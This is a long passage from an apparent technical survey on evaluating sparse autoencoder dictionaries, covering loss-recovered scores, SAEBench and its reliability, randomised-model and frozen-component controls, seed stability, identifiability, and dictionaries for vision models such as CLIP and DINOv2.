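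loss recovered = (H_zero − H_rec) / (H_zero − H_model)

Here H_model is the model's normal prediction loss, H_rec is its loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. For example, if the three losses are 4.00, 4.21 and 5.00, the reconstruction recovers (5.00 − 4.21) / (5.00 − 4.00), or 79%.

Bricken and colleagues report the same figure for their dictionary of 4,096 atoms. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 atoms, recovered 94.5% at the same L1 coefficient. They warn that both percentages are overestimates, because setting the MLP layer to zero gives an especially poor baseline when the rest of the model has learned to work with that layer, including the constant part of its output. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

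The score can depend heavily on the baseline. If a fairer baseline than zeros, such as the average activation vector, raised the loss in the example only to 4.50, the same reconstruction would recover just 58%.

The problem is worse in the residual stream, where replacing activations with zeros erases everything the model has computed so far. On Gemma-7B, the gated and ordinary autoencoders recovered 97% of the loss, which implies a loss of nearly 20 with zeros. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5.

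The increase in loss is therefore more informative than the percentage. Cunningham and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47. The model became about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. This is a substantial loss of information, but it can't be compared directly with the 79%, which was measured on a different kind of layer in another model.

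Even a perfect score would not show that people understand the layer, because atoms without a clear meaning also contribute to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues suggested replacing each atom's real activity with the activity a language model predicts from its description. This would measure fidelity and interpretability together, but they estimated it would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens and a dictionary of 100,000 atoms, at 2023 prices.

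### Changing one behaviour with few atoms

If a dictionary divides the model's activity in a useful way, a few atoms should be enough to change one behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, in which a model should complete a text such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob".

They ran Pythia-410M on this sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". At one layer, they then moved selected atoms in the first run to the strengths they had in the second:

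x_new = x + Σ (c′_j − c_j) d_j

The sum covers the selected atoms, c_j is an atom's strength in the Bob sentence, and c′_j is its strength in the Vanessa sentence. They applied this change at every token and let the model finish running. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its predictions still were from those for the Vanessa sentence.

They chose which atoms to change first using automated circuit discovery, an algorithm that ranks components by how much each helps reduce this divergence. They averaged over 50 pairs of sentences and repeated the procedure with principal components.

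At layer 11, the atoms reached a given divergence with fewer changes and a smaller total change to the activation vectors than the principal components did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity. The sparsest dictionaries could not bring the divergence as low as the others, because they captured less of the original activations.

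The experiment covers one simple task with a fixed sentence pattern, and PCA is a weak baseline. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a stronger baseline on the same task: dictionaries for GPT-2 Small built using labels for the relevant parts of each sentence. Sparse autoencoders found interpretable atoms for the task, but these controlled the model less well than the labelled directions.

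### SAEBench

By 2024, most papers on new training objectives relied mainly on reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to check whether success on that measure carries over to others. It has eight measures:

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Compare prediction losses, with zeros as the baseline |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes an atom, then predicts which of 14 passages activate it |
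| Sparse probing | Train a simple classifier to detect a labelled concept from one, two or five atoms |
| Absorption | Measure how much of the first-letter direction comes from atoms other than the main ones for that letter |
| RAVEL | Copy selected strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove the atoms for gender from a classifier that has confused gender with profession |
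| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the atoms for one class, such as dentists, and compare the damage to its classifier with the damage to the others |
| Unlearning | Suppress atoms for hazardous biology and check that other knowledge survives |

SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set containing only male professors and female nurses. The classifier makes mistakes on balanced data because it relies partly on gender. If removing 20 gender atoms raises its accuracy on balanced data from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained on balanced data would reach 90%, the score is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.67.

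The automated interpretability score uses 14 passages. Only four are sure to activate the atom, and the other ten are random. For a rare atom, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so published dictionaries' typical scores of 0.82 to 0.87 are less impressive than they look.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 atoms, and compared them mostly on Gemma-2-2B. Their main finding is that how well a dictionary reconstructs activations at a given L0 does not reliably predict its other scores. When L0 was below 100, Matryoshka autoencoders ranked fifth of the seven types on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders. But within the usual range of L0, they ranked first on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. ReLU autoencoders had the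 worst loss recovered, but with an L0 above 200 they were the best at detecting a concept with a single atom.

Larger dictionaries generally scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they also had more absorption and, for most types, lower SCR scores. Someone who looked only at the first two measures would choose the largest dictionary and overlook these drawbacks.

The choice of language model also affects the results. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage on SCR with the smaller Pythia-160M. They suspect this model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test. They advise against combining the eight measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

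### How reliable the benchmark is

A benchmark is useful for choosing between dictionaries only if the differences in score are larger than its noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. Chanin used the spread to calculate how far apart two scores, each from a single run, must be to show a real difference with 95% confidence. For sparse probing with one atom, the threshold was 0.035. A newer version called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowered this threshold to 0.004. The threshold was 0.004 for RAVEL and 0.016 for automated interpretability.

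SCR and TPP have more serious problems. With 500 atoms removed, both scores fell as training progressed, as if an untrained dictionary were better. On artificial data, Chanin tested a perfect dictionary made from the true directions, but SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with how well the atoms matched the true directions. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

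This removes two of the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders came first. They still lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, which is enough to show that ranking autoencoders by reconstruction does not give the same order as ranking them by these other measures.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder of a published dictionary, so that every atom kept its encoder unit but received another atom's direction. The reconstructions became useless, but half of the scores did not notice­ably change:

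| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when an atom is active, so they don't measure whether its direction is right. They are suitable for choosing a dictionary to detect concepts, but anyone who plans to change the model's activations also needs a test such as RAVEL.

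Small differences in design remain hard to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each, and the variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed.

### Evaluation practice in 2026

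Papers from 2026 still usually measure reconstruction first. *Aligned Training* (2026) follows SAEBench in its choice of language models and layers, and compares training methods by explained variance and loss recovered at the same L0. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also measures how much of the dictionary is in use. It counts an atom as dead if it is active on fewer than one in a million inputs, groups atoms with nearly identical directions as duplicates, and reports the share of atoms that are neither. It also checks whether different random seeds give consistent dictionaries.

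Automated interpretability remains common, but scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two language models that varied the text collection, the sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. With the 2023 method of predicting activation strengths token by token, the sample of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores on Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

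Scores for individual atoms were especially unstable. Even with SAEBench's detection method, the most stable of the four tested, lasting differences between atoms explained only 7% to 18% of the variation in scores when the sample of examples changed. The ten best atoms in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Averages were much steadier, consistent with the low noise Chanin found when averaging over 1,000 atoms. Automated scores can therefore support a comparison between two dictionaries under identical conditions, but they are a poor way to choose individual atoms for further study.

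An average over all atoms can also hide problems with the ones that contribute most to the codes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure an atom's dominance, its average share of the total strength in a code. In dictionaries with thousands of atoms, the ten most frequently active ones supplied a median of 7.8% of that total, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. Across hundreds of dictionaries, the most dominant atoms were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. A random sample of 1,000 atoms from a dictionary of 65,000 would probably include none of the ten most active, so those ten need a separate score.

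The most useful comparison for a new dictionary is with an established type of the same size, trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training both at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many scores change with L0 and a single pair could mislead. When the difference is small, each type also needs to be trained with several seeds, because repeating only the evaluation does not show how much the dictionaries vary between training runs.

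## Checking for results that chance would also give

SAEBench compares trained dictionaries with one another, so its scores don't show how well a dictionary would do if there were nothing to find. Measuring that requires a control, in which researchers remove something that ought to matter, such as the language model's training, and repeat the whole procedure. If a score barely falls, it is poor evidence that the dictionary captured anything that depends on what they removed.

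### Dictionaries for untrained models

Activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so an atom's apparent meaning could come from the text alone. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the individual weights but removed the structure that training gave them. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

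Many of the shuffled model's atoms respond to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. A language model can easily describe such an atom and predict when it will be active. Others respond to seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

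Effects on the output are further evidence that the real model's atoms are not just patterns in the text. If ablating an atom harms the predictions that its label suggests it should affect, then the weights after the MLP layer, which were not used to train the dictionary, must process that direction in a way that matches the label.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

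- **New random weights throughout**, drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix.
- **New random weights except for the embeddings**, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.
- **The model before training**, using the published starting weights.
- **Random inputs.** The trained model receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so the same word never looks the same twice.

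For each version, they trained TopK dictionaries on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many atoms as dimensions. A language model described 100 atoms from each dictionary and then judged whether marked tokens activated the atom. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for random inputs were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random weights. A subset of the experiments used a billion tokens and gave similar results.

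The gap was wider in the smallest model, possibly because its dictionaries were smaller. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's dictionaries had 32,768 atoms, too few to give each token its own, while the largest model's had 262,144. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so a large enough dictionary can assign an atom to every token.

The published examples fit this explanation. Heap and colleagues show nine atoms from the random versions of the largest model, and each responds to one token in the examples given. One is active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Although this atom is simple, the language model described it poorly, as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

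The best reply to the original title of Heap and colleagues' paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, is their own later analysis, which measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in models with random weights. Only the trained model had atoms that were both active on many different tokens and well described. In the later version, Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, and they state explicitly that they are not claiming sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

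Heap and colleagues also cite earlier research on chess, in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A concept such as a knight fork does not correspond to a single token, so having one atom per token would be of little use in chess.

The geometry of the atoms can also distinguish the two cases. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two sets of dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI trained with the same recipe, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a randomly initialised copy. The paper measures leverage, roughly how much each atom contributes to covering the space of activations. Leverage was more uneven for the trained model at all ten layers, while for the random copy it stayed close to the minimum. This is only one pair of models, but it is evidence that the dictionary depends on the activations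 it is trained on.

### Recovering known directions

Comparison with a randomised model can show whether the atoms depend on what the language model learned, but not whether they are the right atoms, because nobody knows the right atoms for a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a direction as recovered if an atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

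When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. Yet these three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance.

In a second test, the most common directions appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. This long tail is closer to the frequencies seen in dictionaries for language models. All four objectives explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

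Explained variance can be high when recovery is low because a minority of directions account for most of the activity. By a rough calculation with these frequencies, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all the activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK therefore found the directions behind nearly all the activity, but its explained variance was no better than that of the other three. Its remaining error must come largely from choosing the wrong atoms or strengths for each vector.

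The test is also a very hard one. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active atoms out of n grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). Here, 20 × ln(3,200/20) is about 101, and the space has 100 dimensions. The constant of proportionality depends on the method, so this isn't an exact boundary, but the test lies near the limit of what sparse recovery allows even with the true dictionary. For the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms and an L0 of 160, the same formula gives about 980, well below the 2,304 dimensions available. (The true number of concepts in Gemma is unknown, so this comparison is only a guide.)

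The problem is even harder for a one-layer encoder. Suppose its weights equal the true directions and all 20 active strengths are 1. Interference then shifts a typical reading by about 0.45. About 40 absent atoms would have readings above 1, along with about 10 of the 20 present atoms.

This is a good reason not to apply the 7% to 9% to language models, but it does not explain why the three objectives failed. TopK recovered equally common directions almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that limiting every vector to a fixed number of active atoms gives training fewer ways to settle on a different set of atoms.

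They repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with more realistic artificial data in which some directions appear only together with others. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its nearest atom was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other objectives. Raising L0 to 100 improved the results for every objective, but TopK still did best. Using the benchmark's recommended training settings, Chanin obtained averages of 0.56 to 0.79 from 35 dictionaries of five other types. Chanin's averages cover only atoms matched one to one with directions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the training settings probably matter as well as the objective.

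Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artefact of artificial data, because when they froze parts of the autoencoder on Gemma, TopK's scores fell no further than those of other objectives. But the frozen tests do not measure recovery of true directions, so it is hard to draw that conclusion from them.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

If good scores require learned atoms, then an autoencoder that cannot learn them should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three baselines:

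- **Frozen decoder.** Every atom keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Nearly frozen decoder.** Each atom starts in a random direction and can turn, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that detect each atom stay random, while the thresholds and the atoms' directions learn.

The idea for the nearly frozen decoder came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of a JumpReLU training run, the autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most atoms had hardly turned from their random starting directions.

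In the headline results, the best baseline for each measure scored close to fully trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one atom, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one attribute in RAVEL. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The next table gives the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

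| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing came from the nearly frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Even the frozen decoder is not completely random, since Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly at random instead, it explained only 43% of the variance.

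Probing with one atom is also noisy. The difference of 0.029 between the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison of single runs. With five atoms, the trained dictionary leads the best baseline by 0.052, which is above the threshold of 0.012.

The editing scores should also be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing, which would be about 0.5. RAVEL averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, and such an edit would fail completely on the first and succeed on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only about 0.05 above that score, while the trained dictionary's 0.720 is about 0.22 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained dictionary scored only 0.51, so the baselines' scores of about 0.49 to 0.51 are little evidence of whether learning matters.

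Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with the baselines 30 times on each measure, across both language models, two objectives and five versions of the baselines. The fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one atom and 20 for editing.

The nearly frozen decoder remains the most interesting baseline because it matches the trained one at editing. However, requiring each atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start still allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. Its final direction can be 0.8 times its start plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given concept, and training can raise that to about 0.6 within this limit.

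Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom could reach a given direction exactly is below one in 10^315. This is a good argument against exact recovery, but an atom can be useful for changing a concept without pointing exactly along it. When they tightened the limit on how far atoms could turn to a cosine similarity of 0.95, or 18 degrees, the editing score was still 0.681 and the explained variance 69%. With no turning from the same kind of random start, they were 0.562 and 43%. A small turn evidently accounts for much of the improvement, at least on these two measures.

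Each baseline also tests only the measures that depend on its frozen part. Automated interpretability and probing depend on when atoms are active, not on the decoder's directions. Freezing the decoder probably won't ruin these scores, because the encoder can still be trained to detect useful features. The frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline for these measures. Only about 30% of its atoms had automated interpretability scores above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

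The experiment still undermines any argument that a dictionary must have found the model's true concepts because it scores 0.9 for interpretability or explains 80% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Training again and comparing the atoms

An atom that appears in only one training run may result from the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 atoms on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

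The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their atoms. For a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's atoms had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched no matter how many runs they added.

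The overlap fell as the dictionary or the number of active atoms grew, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty, so the objective that recovered artificial directions best was among the less stable ones on real activations. Earlier studies found overlaps above 90% for GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Many unmatched atoms are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Matched atoms had higher scores on average, but unmatched ones are not all noise, so a single run can miss concepts that another finds.

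The choice of matching algorithm matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) pairs each atom with its most similar counterpart, even if several atoms then share a partner. Of all the atoms matched by either this method or the Hungarian algorithm, 98% were matched by both.

Requiring atoms to match one at a time matters more. Suppose one run learns three atoms along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The second set is also at right angles to one another, but no atom in it has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any atom in the first. None of the atoms match, although both sets span the same space.

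Something similar seems to happen in practice. According to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that atoms which change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces which do recur. This is more reassuring for someone who wants to know what a layer represents overall than for someone who has labelled one of those atoms and wants to use it as a detector. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing groups of atoms and whole dictionaries as well as single atoms.

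Similar directions also do not guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends ablating both atoms in each matched pair and reporting how many pairs have matching effects on the model's output, as well as how many have high cosine similarity.

Changing the amount of data causes further disagreement. Only 2% of the atoms in Ghosh and colleagues' smallest BatchTopK dictionary had a match in the largest. Without the similarity threshold, the encoder and decoder pairings still agreed on a partner for 67% of atoms, but atoms paired this way can respond to unrelated text. In one pair of ReLU atoms with moderate similarity, the first responded to words about medicine, particularly cancer, and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

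Even these overlaps may be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched atoms have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Similarly, Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries used the same seed, which may partly explain why atoms match across layers.

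An atom can recur across seeds without being meaningful. In Nanda's replication of the 2023 work, the uninterpretable cluster of almost dead atoms had the same encoder direction when training used another seed. Absorption and hedging can also recur, because they result from the training objective and the data.

### Is there a single dictionary to find?

Whether more data and better training could eventually remove the disagreement depends on identifiability. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the objective determine its atoms uniquely, apart from their order. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms if four conditions hold:

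1. Both runs optimise the same objective for the same kind of data.
2. With enough data, the average loss on the sample approaches the average loss on all possible data.
3. Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
4. All dictionaries with the lowest possible loss have the same atoms.

More data helps meet the second condition and usually the third, but it cannot make the fourth hold. The fourth condition fails in the earlier example of two concepts at right angles, where the true directions and a tilted pair both reconstructed the data perfectly, so more data would not have shown which pair was right.

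Paulo and Belrose emphasise the third condition, because different starting weights can lead training to different local optima. The remedy would then be a better training method, and the higher overlap after longer training gives some support for this. The two causes are hard to tell apart on a real model because nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) argue that the problem lies in the ordinary training objective, which uses the activations of one layer and does not account for how the model computes them or what later layers do with them. They instead treat the layers as steps in time and approximate the change from one layer to the next with a linear map on a set of functions of the residual stream. The map's eigenvalues, which describe how its basic patterns grow or shrink from layer to layer, do not depend on the choice of coordinates.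 Under their assumptions, the error in estimating these eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

Different researchers could reproduce this result, but it is not easy to interpret. On the indirect object task, the patterns predicted the effects of ablation better than random directions did but worse than principal components did. Dhor and Chen's test for whether two models share the same structure also classified two models with the same architecture but different training seeds as distinct. They conclude that being identifiable is different from being understandable to people.

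Their argument shows that the ordinary objective does not guarantee a unique set of atoms tied to the model's computation. The objective can still find the right atoms in some cases. TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions in the favourable artificial case without any information about other layers. The low overlap between seeds suggests that real activations are not favourable in the same way for many atoms.

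### Controls to ask for

These controls are affordable for a single dictionary. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' runs took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card. A paper that presents a new dictionary or training objective should include the following:

- **A randomised language model**, with the same training recipe and the same scoring. Atoms that respond to only one token need a separate average, so that they cannot raise the score for the rest.
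- **Artificial data with known directions**, including rare and correlated ones. The number of active directions should be realistic for the space, and the results should show recovery separately for common and rare directions.
- **A frozen encoder and a frozen decoder**, trained on the same data. The frozen encoder is the more useful comparison for detecting concepts, and the frozen decoder for editing. Each score also needs the value that guessing, or an edit with no effect, would produce.
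- **At least three independent seeds**, with the matching rule and threshold stated. If a conclusion depends on one atom, that atom should reappear in the other runs, and ablating its counterparts should have the same effect.

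## Training dictionaries on vision models

Sparse coding began with photographs, and the autoencoders developed for language models work on image models with little change. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of a convolutional image classifier whose neurons other researchers had already studied individually. One family of these neurons detects curves, each at a particular angle. The dictionaries contained additional curve detectors that filled gaps in this family, so studying single neurons had missed part of what the layer represents. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies the same network and reports examples of superposition across layers.

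Most later studies use vision transformers, often CLIP or DINOv2. CLIP, from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. DINOv2, from Meta, was trained on images without any text.

### Patches, summary tokens and the supply of data

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch has an activation vector at every layer. Many models add a summary token, usually called CLS, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information from all of them.

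A dictionary can be trained on the patch vectors or on the summary token's vector. Patch atoms show where something is, which suits textures, parts of objects and edits to one region. Summary-token atoms describe the image as a whole. It makes sense to train on whichever vector the rest of the system uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses the summary token for most of its work on CLIP, but trains another dictionary on CLIP's patch vectors to steer LLaVA, a language model that takes those vectors as input.

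The summary token provides very little data because each image yields only one summary vector. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of these studies use, has about 1.3 million training images, whereas Bricken and colleagues took 8 billion vectors from text. Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 4,096, so they used each vector about 320 times. In language models, this kind of repetition produced more dead atoms.

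Patches give almost 200 times as many vectors, but neighbouring patches of sky or lawn are nearly alike, so the gain is smaller than that. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao et al., 2025) trains on a random sample of the patch vectors.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that turn a year of satellite observations into one vector for every 10-metre square of land. The paper's training set covers 100,000 sites, each 64 by 64 squares.

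| Study | Models | Vectors | Atoms | Distinct vectors available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP (large) | Summary token | Up to about 65,000 | 1.3 million |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 (both base size) | Patches | 24,576 | About 250 million |
| Benson and colleagues | AlphaEarth and Tessera | 10-metre squares | 512 to 2,048 | About 410 million |

### Reading an atom from parts of an image

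To interpret a patch atom, researchers find the images on which it activates most strongly and shade each patch by the strength of the activation. These images are more ambiguous than text. If the shading covers a blue jay's wing, the atom could stand for birds, feathers, the colour blue or a fine texture, and researchers need more images to tell which.

Stevens and colleagues used this approach on a CLIP atom that seemed to represent Brazil. It responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They found an atom in DINOv2's dictionary that responded to the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Another CLIP atom responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and they found no equivalent in DINOv2's dictionary.

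They conclude that training with captions gives CLIP abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few hand-picked atoms from one dictionary per model. A model can represent a concept that has no atom in its dictionary, as Claude does with the London boroughs missing from its own.

The shaded region can also mislead. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which analyses a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2, describes "Elsewhere" atoms that matter for classification and are active outside an object, but only when the object is in the image. Someone looking only at the shaded patches would label such an atom as background. Other atoms are active only on DINOv2's registers, extra tokens that, like the summary token, have no location. Shading patches cannot reveal these atoms, which represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

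CLIP places images and texts in one space, so an atom's direction can be compared directly with the vectors of words, a shortcut that ordinary language models do not allow. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary on CLIP's vectors for about 3 million captioned images, then gave each atom the closest of 20,000 common English words. In a user study, people found the top images of these atoms more consistent than those of CLIP's own neurons. Consistency fell as the match between atom and word weakened, so researchers can use the similarity to help judge which names to trust.

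The quality of the names is limited by the vocabulary. Two atoms were named "bridge" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list. When they removed "bridge" instead, the atoms were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge, respectively. The method also uses only the atom's direction, so it does not check when the atom is active.

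### From blue feathers to a different bird

Images that look alike do not show that an atom affects the output, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out for an aircraft classifier. Stevens and colleagues followed one atom all the way from its top images to a changed prediction:

1. They took a photograph that a classifier built on CLIP correctly labelled as a blue jay, and selected the patches on the bird's wing.
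2. They computed a code for each selected patch, added the codes together and looked at the strongest atoms.
3. The images with the highest strengths for one of these atoms showed blue feathers, which suggested a label.
4. They lowered the atom's strength, decoded the result and added back the part of each activation vector that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.
5. The classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

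As in the ablations on language models, step 4 changes only the chosen atom's contribution. The classifier's new answer is a bird that differs from the original answer in the way expected from the label. If the edit had merely damaged the image's representation, the new answer could have been any bird.

They did the same with an atom for sand in DINOv2, using a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing the atom in every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged. Both experiments are persuasive as demonstrations, but the examples were selected. A success rate over many atoms and a comparison with random directions of the same size would show how typical these results are.

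Rao and colleagues provide numbers for a related test. They trained a classifier to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds using only five atoms per class. In the training photographs, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so the background gave the answer away. They then removed either the atoms unrelated to birds or the atoms for birds:

| Test photographs | All atoms | Only bird atoms | No bird atoms |
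|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

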